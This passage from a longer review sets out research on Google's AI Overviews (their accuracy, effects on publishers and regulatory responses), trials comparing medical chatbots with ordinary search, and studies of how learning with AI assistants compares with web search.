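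Overviews do not hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study by other researchers that found more comments in Reddit communities after Overviews arrived, perhaps because Overviews often cite Reddit. But sites that depend on advertising lose income when they lose visits, and Xu and colleagues found display advertisements on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited.

This harm to publishers doesn't mean that search has become worse for users, because an Overview that answers a question correctly saves them a visit to another site. Publishers' losses could still reduce the quality of search later, if fewer people find it worthwhile to write the pages that Overviews summarise.

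### How often Overviews are wrong

The New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to test how often Overviews give the right answer. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers for testing language models. Oumi's software entered each question into Google, captured the Overview and had the AI model GPT-5 mark the answer. A second model checked whether the linked sources supported each statement in the Overview.

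The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In February, 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

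An unsupported statement may still be true. The Overview may have drawn on a page it didn't link to. Oumi also checked statements only against the passages the links pointed to, so some of the support may have been elsewhere on the page. But a user who follows the links to check an answer will often be unable to confirm it.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers differ by no more than about three percentage points. That addresses the wrong answers but not the choice of questions. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so Overviews may do better on everyday searches. The New York Times multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year and estimated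 tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on simple searches, such as shop opening times, as on hard trivia.

Xu and colleagues ran real trending queries, which produced 7,583 Overviews. An AI model extracted 98,020 claims from these Overviews, checked them against the full text of the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Human annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

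Even 11.0% is probably too high. The researchers could not read posts on social media and video sites, which Overviews often cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The study also counted weather forecasts as errors when the web page had changed before the software read it. Support was highest for health questions, at about 95% of claims.

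These audits each found that Overviews often contain claims their sources don't support, though the reported rates differ threefold. Oumi found that a third of all claims were unsupported, but it used harder questions and checked shorter passages.

### The missing error rate

Neither audit measured how often the same people would have found the right answer from the links alone, a gap The Decoder points out in Oumi's test. In the experiments on SUVs and videos, people using the older tool were right 76% to 93% of the time, so accuracy with links alone could easily be above or below 91%.

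The rise from 85% to 91% is between one generation of Overviews and the next, so it shows that Google improved its summaries. It would show that search improved only if Overviews were already as good as the links or became better than them.

Counting the unsupported claims in AI Overviews without counting the mistakes people make when they use the links themselves also makes the links look like a perfect alternative. When an Overview contradicts the page it cites, a careful reader of that page would have avoided the mistake. But readers also skim, misremember and give up, and some pages are wrong.

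Xu and colleagues make one comparison with ordinary search, on the credibility of sources. They used a published score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of websites. The pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first link alone averaged 0.78 on searches where Overview sources averaged 0.74. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the clicks that Overviews displaced came mostly from the top few results, so on this measure people make fewer visits to pages that are slightly more credible than the Overview's own sources. The differences are small, and about half of the links on the first page had no score.

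An Overview can summarize a credible source incorrectly, and what matters is what users end up believing. To measure this, researchers could use the browser extension to hide Overviews from half of a group, ask everyone the same questions drawn from real searches, and record the answers and the time taken. None of the research described here does this for Google's Overviews. Since people rarely follow an Overview's links, they probably catch few of its errors, which raises the accuracy Overviews need to leave users no worse off than search without them.

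### What regulators have done

Regulators have concentrated on publishers. The most specific rule comes from Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google on 3 June 2026 to give websites effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses that content (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). A website can now keep its pages out of Overviews, and Google may not rank it lower in ordinary search for doing so. Google must also credit its sources properly and give publishers data on how people engage with their material.

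The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, plus three more months to let publishers control individual pages. The CMA could impose these rules because it had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search. According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, the CMA found that AI features gave Google too much control over how it collects and displays British news content. The order covers control, transparency and attribution, and rests on findings about market power, not on a finding that Overviews make searchers better or worse informed.

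The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI without fair payment or a workable way to refuse. It then asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out was useful to them, with answers due on 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In October, five French publisher groups added evidence from the launch of Overviews in France that July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. A separate EU decision in July 2026 found that Google had favoured its own services in search results, but it did not cover Overviews.

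Turkey has moved faster, with an interim order of 8 October 2026 that requires Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and stay in ordinary search, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

In the United States, the main challenge has come from private lawsuits. Penske Media, a magazine publisher, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that Google forces publishers to supply content for AI while cutting the traffic they depend on. Sen said in the podcast interview that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had not done much.

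In an article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out will restore much traffic, because they argue that the summary itself keeps people from clicking. A newspaper that withdraws its pages will still appear below an Overview written from other sites' pages, and may lose the few clicks that its citation would have brought. They suggest making source links more prominent and paying publishers. They add that their experiment doesn't establish a breach of antitrust law.

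## Chatbots and ordinary search for medical questions

People with a new symptom used to type it into a search engine or look it up on a health website, and many now describe it to a chatbot instead. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a national poll in which one in four American adults reported using AI tools for health advice. Medical questions are harder to ask than questions about SUVs or plant diversity, because people often don't know which details matter. A wrong answer can also lead someone to stay at home during an emergency.

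*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people's usual methods. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life, and revised them until they agreed on the right next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

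Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 British adults online, paid each £2.25 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

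Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose a next step and named the conditions behind their choice. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list, even if their other guesses were wrong. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

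| | Models alone | People with a chatbot | People with their usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | a little under half |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

A little under half of the control group named a relevant condition, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group also did better at identifying the more serious "red flag" conditions. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing what to do next. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

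### Where the conversations broke down

All three models named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time when given the whole scenario. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time, often leaving out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and in only seven of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and got narrow replies.

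The models also made mistakes. In two conversations a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. One model recommended calling a partial American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

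The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

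The break-even formula gives an idea of how much a more knowledgeable model would help. If a conversation counts as "right" when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, *p* is about 0.69. Then *r* is at most 0.345 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.5, and it is that high only if no participant found the answer without the chatbot's help (*w* = 0). At that *r*, a chatbot that mentioned a relevant condition every time would lead about 50% of its users to the right answer, roughly the same as the control group. To do clearly better, a chatbot would also have to raise *r*, for example by offering one well-explained suggestion instead of several.

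### Why the test scores pointed the other way

The first and last columns of the table imply that chatbots would double the public's success at naming conditions if users passed on the whole problem and accepted the answer. Users could nearly do this in the SUV experiment, by pasting in the question and copying out a vehicle. Patients have to decide what to mention, and doctors interview them because they often can't judge what is relevant.

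Chatbots' scores on medical exam questions also overstate how well people do when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on these questions than its users did at naming conditions, and in 26 it scored higher than they did at choosing the next step. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer could not correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

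A second language model can play the patient, which is cheaper than testing with people. The researchers ran 300 such conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice the rate of the real participants. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario did not predict how well real participants named conditions, and only weakly predicted how well they chose the next step. For most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people varied.

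The result may not carry over to patients today. Participants were paid a small fee to imagine symptoms, and someone in pain might tell a chatbot more. The scenarios covered common illnesses, which people may recognise or find easily with a search engine, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that rarer ones might give different results. All three models date from 2024. The researchers call their findings a lower bound, but they doubt that higher test scores will necessarily lead to better results for users.

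The same gap has appeared among doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. The review reports a median score of 76% for doctors using GPT-4 and 74% for those using conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, so explanations such as poor prompting or doctors sticking to their first impression are guesses.

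### A wrong summary above the links

An AI summary on a results page needs less from the user than a chatbot does, because a short query is enough. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a summary is wrong. They asked each of 261 people one of three yes-or-no questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps low back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews of medical evidence, which found that only melatonin works.

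One group saw ten ordinary links. A second saw the links below a summary by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer the medical question incorrectly. The third saw the same page as the second group, plus a chatbot "copilot" that taught people to check sources but would not answer the question.

| | Links only | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
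| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary lowered people's accuracy by about 23 percentage points, but they were just as confident. People who also had the copilot were nine points more accurate than those with the summary alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the copilot made up for some of the loss at most. People talked to it for about three minutes, nearly always before they searched, and then opened fewer pages. One person told it that it wasn't helping.

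Ordinary links also misled people. Result snippets saying only that a treatment works were about twice as common as those saying only that it doesn't, and nearly everyone who clicked on a one-sided snippet chose a positive one. Across all three groups, 89% answered correctly about melatonin, 42% about antioxidants and 33% about traction.

The experiment measured the harm from a wrong summary (*w* = 0.43) but had no group shown a correct one, so *r* is unknown. If we assume that people shown a correct summary would be right 90% of the time, summaries would beat the links on these questions once about half the summaries were correct. Real summaries are probably correct much more often than that, judging by the audits of Google's AI Overviews. Bink and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that people over-rely on wrong summaries, but it doesn't show that health searchers would be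 better off without summaries.

### Trials in which AI helped

One response to the failures in the Oxford conversations is to have the chatbot lead the interview. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without a chatbot interview beforehand. The chatbot took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients, care partners, health workers and doctors had helped design the chatbot.

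Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the chatbot's report than the basic one, so most of the saving remained. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they saved time overall only if they used it while already waiting. They rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the control group.

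The specialists rated the chatbot's reports far more useful than the control group's, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. These problems are less likely to explain the difference in consultation times. This chatbot ran on a small model of the GPT-4 generation, so its advantage over the Oxford chatbots probably came from asking the questions itself and passing its findings to a doctor instead of leaving the patient to act on them.

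Tan and colleagues, all at Google, tested the interview more directly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than those in the Oxford study. They compared two versions of a chatbot that used this model in the same app. One had a minimal prompt, and the other followed a set procedure for preparing a patient to see a doctor. It asked about symptoms and history, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the minimal-prompt ones. Among patients who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared with the structured version and 57.0% with the minimal-prompt version.

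This is good evidence that instructions matter as well as the model. The trial did not include a search engine, so it does not show whether either version beats one. The analysis included only 802 of the 5,960 people randomised, mostly because the rest never started, and the survey covered about half the conversations. Clinicians' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, so a patient's satisfaction was a poor guide to quality here too.

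AI has helped professionals in some trials. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

The largest trial took place in ordinary clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that reads the officer's notes and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The tool uses GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), which also describes an officer in Nairobi who says it helped her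 refer an infant with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had AI. Patients' health did not measurably improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

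The officers mostly relied on the advice too little. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts judged 72% of the officers' responses unjustified. As in the Oxford study, people received good advice but didn't use it, although here they had medical training.

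### What companies launched, and on what evidence

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a month before the Oxford study appeared in *Nature Medicine*. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the company designed it to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". This is much the same decision that chatbots failed to improve in the Oxford study. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, its own benchmark for health AI. A benchmark provides evidence about the first column of the Oxford table, but the Oxford results are a reason not to infer the second column from it.

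Researchers outside the company soon used written cases to test the product's advice on how urgently people need care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that failures in such tests are partly due to how the questions are asked. That is a fair reason for caution about good scores as well as poor ones, but the study had no human participants.

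OpenAI responded to the Oxford study by saying that the model had since been phased out and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that a spokesperson cited internal data showing far fewer common mistakes, including in potentially urgent situations. The claim is probably true, given how quickly the models have improved. But GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, so there was little room for improvement on that measure, and OpenAI's data don't measure what users decide.

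The makers of the Kenyan tool did test it in real clinics. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health published a study of nearly 40,000 visits in which, Devex reported, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. The randomised trial that followed also found better decisions on paper, but could not show that patients recovered more often. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend theirs.

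Google has also tested a diagnostic chatbot on patients. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 people at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before an appointment, and that in more than half of cases its suggestions included the diagnosis doctors later confirmed. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the preset safety criteria, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it does not show how the appointments would have gone if patients had prepared with a search engine or not at all.

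## What people know after learning with AI

In the trials of chatbots for search and health questions, people answered with the tool still open, so the trials don't show what they learned. Often that doesn't matter, because a person who looks up a shop's opening hours has no reason to remember them. But people also use chatbots to study or to learn skills for work, and then it matters what they can do without the tool. Understanding a subject also helps people use the tool safely, because those who don't understand it are less able to notice the AI's errors.

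### Advice written after a chatbot or a web search

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to test whether people learn less from a chatbot's summary than from web links. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, appeared in PNAS Nexus in October 2025.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. The researchers randomly assigned them to read up on the subject with ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked, then asked them to write the advice. The ChatGPT group spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, put less thought and time into the writing, and felt less ownership of the result. Their advice was also shorter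 and more alike from one person to the next.

Other people then judged the advice without knowing how the writer had learned about the topic. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators found the advice written after chatbot use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

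Melumad and Yun's explanation is that web search makes people do work that a chatbot does for them when it summarizes a topic. Someone reading about gardens on Google has to choose pages, interpret them and reconcile their advice on, for example, when to plant tomatoes. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad calls this extra work "friction" and argues that it produces a deeper and more personal grasp of the topic.

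The second experiment, with 1,979 people, tested whether the difference arose simply because Google users see more varied information. Everyone typed a single query, and the researchers then showed them the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary readers still wrote sparser advice. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with an AI Overview, this time for advice on living more healthily, and the summary again did worse. These experiments add to the browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which didn't measure what people learned.

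Adding links to the chatbot didn't help either. Melumad writes that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to open the sources. This fits evidence that few people click the links in an AI Overview.

Several of the outcomes are self-reports, including how much people felt they had learned, how much thought they put in, and how far the advice felt like their own. The finding about chatbots with links rests on how shallow people said their own knowledge was. The time spent, the length of the advice and its similarity to other people's are not self-reported. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged depth from these reports, human evaluations and text-analysis software. None of these is a test with right answers. Short, bland advice may come from someone who knows little about gardening or from someone who knows enough but made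 little effort, and the researchers paid participants the same whatever they wrote.

The agreement across experiments is good evidence that the effect is real, but not that it is large. An experiment with 1,979 people can detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread), which few readers of the advice would notice. The chatbot users also spent less time learning, which may explain part of the difference.

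### Learning political facts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, measured learning in a different way and found no loss compared with internet search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey taken after the July 2024 general election. The survey suggested that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information, and that 87% of those users thought it accurate. Because the survey measured use rather than learning, the researchers then ran randomised trials.

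In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control for changes caused by answering twice.

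Researching a topic made people believe true statements more and false ones less. On the scale of the study's statistical model, the average gap between belief in true and false statements was 0.67, and doing the research widened it by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine widened the gap by only a further 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). People with chatbots took 17.9 minutes for the two topics, compared with 19.8 for people with search engines.

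Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat effects smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and they concluded that there was no meaningful difference because their interval covers that whole range. But the usual test of equivalence requires the interval to lie entirely inside the range. On these figures, chatbot users could have learned anywhere from about a third less to half more than search users. The trial found no sign that they learned less, but "as effectively" in its title slightly overstates the result.

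Another trial, with 1,711 people, tested chatbots that the researchers had instructed either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed afterwards. Persuasion had a large effect on which eBook people chose in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but people in this trial were rating factual claims rather than choosing products.

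In an American study, *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, Google or no help. People learned about as much with ChatGPT as with Google, and more with either than with no help, though those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the content somewhat better.

These results are compatible with Melumad and Yun's findings because the trials tested whether people could recognise true statements about immigration, which takes less understanding than writing useful advice from memory. People can recognise a fact equally well whether they read it in a summary or found it on a web page. The two groups in the British trial also spent almost the same time on research, whereas Melumad and Yun's chatbot users stopped sooner. So people may learn about as much per minute from chatbots as from search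 engines but spend less time using them.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning with a quiz with right answers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a coding assistant. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

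Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. All of them had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The researchers left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily look up syntax.

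In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it. In the second, about a quarter did, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. A trial without such checks would tend to underestimate the difference between the groups, because many people in the control group would be using AI.

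People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did worse than roughly three quarters of the control group. The estimate is imprecise because only 52 people took part, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. A likely reason is that people without AI had more practice. Their median participant ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the control group's errors came from misusing Trio, and fixing them meant learning how Trio works.

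The control group also said they had learned more, which agrees with the quiz results. This makes the self-reports in Melumad and Yun's experiments somewhat easier to believe.

In return for the loss, the AI group was only slightly faster on average, and the difference could easily be chance. The time limit probably hid some of the saving, because four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The tasks were also new to everybody, so the result is weak evidence about programmers working on code they know.

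Shen and Tamkin then watched the recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
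| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the bottom half, who used AI thoughtfully, averaged about 69%. The control group, which had no AI, averaged about two thirds, so the thoughtful users learned only about as much as people without AI. They also took about as long, at 22 to 24 minutes compared with about 23. The four people who delegated everything saved a few minutes but learned far less. On this evidence, hardly anyone both saved time with the assistant and learned the library as well as they would have without it.

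The table can't show that the way people used AI caused their scores. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger learners. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

The assistant in this experiment responded only when asked, while newer coding tools write and run whole programs themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, because composing a question makes people think about the task. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Debugging skills are also useful for working with these tools, since someone who can't debug Trio code can't check Trio code that an AI wrote.

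### Work beyond people's training

Organisations are often less interested in teaching staff new skills than in having them do tasks that would otherwise need a specialist. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether generative AI could help consultants do this at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in spring 2024. Of the 986 consultants they randomised, 573 began the experiment and 487 finished it. Most had little or no coding experience.

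Each consultant attempted two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were to clean and combine two datasets in Python, to find mistakes in a statistical analysis, and to build a model predicting football results. BCG's data scientists designed them with OpenAI researchers so that ChatGPT could guide people but would get the answers wrong on its own. One group had GPT-4 and a short training session on how to use it. The control group had a training session on Google, the programming forum Stack Overflow and similar sites, so the study compared GPT-4 with the tools consultants would otherwise have used.

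Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. On coding, their scores were close to those of 44 BCG data scientists who did the same tasks without AI.

Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. An earlier version of *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, said the ChatGPT group retained "little to no knowledge". The later version says only that there is no evidence that the ChatGPT group became better at answering such questions, which is closer to what the trial measured. The control group had also spent up to three hours on these problems, so equal scores don't show that the ChatGPT group learned nothing. Five questions are a rough measure of knowledge, and one asked for the probability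 of three heads in three coin tosses, which practice at cleaning data in Python might not help anyone answer.

The trial found a big improvement in the work but no detectable gain or loss in knowledge. A consultant who has produced a good analysis with ChatGPT may therefore be unable to defend it in a meeting or fix it later. Wiles and colleagues recommend that someone with a deep understanding of data science oversee such work. BCG, by contrast, presented the results as "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether generative AI can expand workers' capabilities.

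Although GPT-4 helped the consultants, working with it made them worse at judging when to doubt it. Before and after the tasks, they estimated how likely it was to solve various problems, such as choosing the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. For each of the four problems in the second survey that GPT-4 couldn't solve, those who had worked with it were 5 to 10 points more confident that it could. Such overconfidence puts people at risk of relying on the tool too much, though the consultants who began the experiment overconfident still gained a great deal from ChatGPT.

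A trial with German apprentices found similar gains and a better result for understanding. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly assigned 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools to have ChatGPT or to work without the internet. After a warm-up task, the apprentices did one task from their curriculum and two designed to go beyond it. ChatGPT roughly doubled scores, raising them by 26 to 44 percentage points, and by 26 to 31 points on the two harder tasks.

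Right after each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood it at least as well as the others, and better on several tasks. Brosch and colleagues contrast this with Shen and Tamkin's result.

However, Shen and Tamkin's control group could search the web and learned from what they found, whereas the German control group had nothing to consult. The German researchers chose that condition because it matches the apprentices' exams, which makes sense for comparing AI with unaided competence. But an apprentice stuck on a network problem at work would look it up. The trial therefore shows that people understand a hard task better with ChatGPT than with no help, but it didn't test whether they understand it better than with a search engine.

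ChatGPT also got apprentices to attempt tasks they might otherwise have skipped. Its effect on whether they submitted an answer was largest on the task where unaided apprentices did worst. Someone who gives up after two minutes learns very little, so an assistant that keeps people working can help them understand more even if it does much of the thinking.

### Why some studies find a loss

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement between these studies, and whether the AI explains things or only supplies answers probably accounts for some of the rest. Patterns in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest this, and a trial of 95 undergraduates with no background in construction engineering gives firmer evidence because it randomised the guidance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of learning trials, reports that students who followed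 a structured way of questioning the AI beat students who had only lecture slides by 0.86 standard deviations on a later test without AI. Students who used the AI as they pleased beat the slides-only group by only 0.09. Brosch and colleagues cite a study in which high school students who had used an unrestricted AI tutor did worse in maths exams taken without it.

Guidance doesn't always help, however. In another trial covered by the review, students took an exam without AI and were rewarded for doing well. Neither those who had learned with unrestricted AI nor those who had learned with guided AI differed detectably from the control group, and the guided students' scores were, if anything, slightly lower.

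Motive may also matter. The students in that trial had a reason to learn, and access to AI did them no measurable harm even though they attempted fewer practice questions. Shen and Tamkin's participants received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, although Anthropic says they knew that a quiz would follow. Several of those with AI said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked, and one described feeling lazy. A new employee who will use the library for the next two years has more reason to ask for explanations. But Hedrih notes that Melumad and Yun found the same pattern with topics that mattered personally to participants, so low stakes can't be the whole explanation.

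None of these trials randomised how much people cared about learning. AI developers have started to offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but comparing people who turn them on with everyone else would introduce a selection effect.

The timing of the tests doesn't explain the split, because nearly every study tested people within minutes of finishing. Tests that soon can't separate lasting knowledge from short-term memory. In a rare exception described in the review, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 practised Python over ten sessions with or without OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model. Those with Codex did far better during practice but no better on an immediate test without it. A week later they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test of modifying code, but with so few learners this could be chance.

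In a longer trial, registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers were to draft and criticise parts of patents with and without AI, then do so again three months later. The raters would not know which group had written what. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that among 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, those who had used the AI tool for three months did better than the control group by 0.32 standard deviations even when they worked without it.

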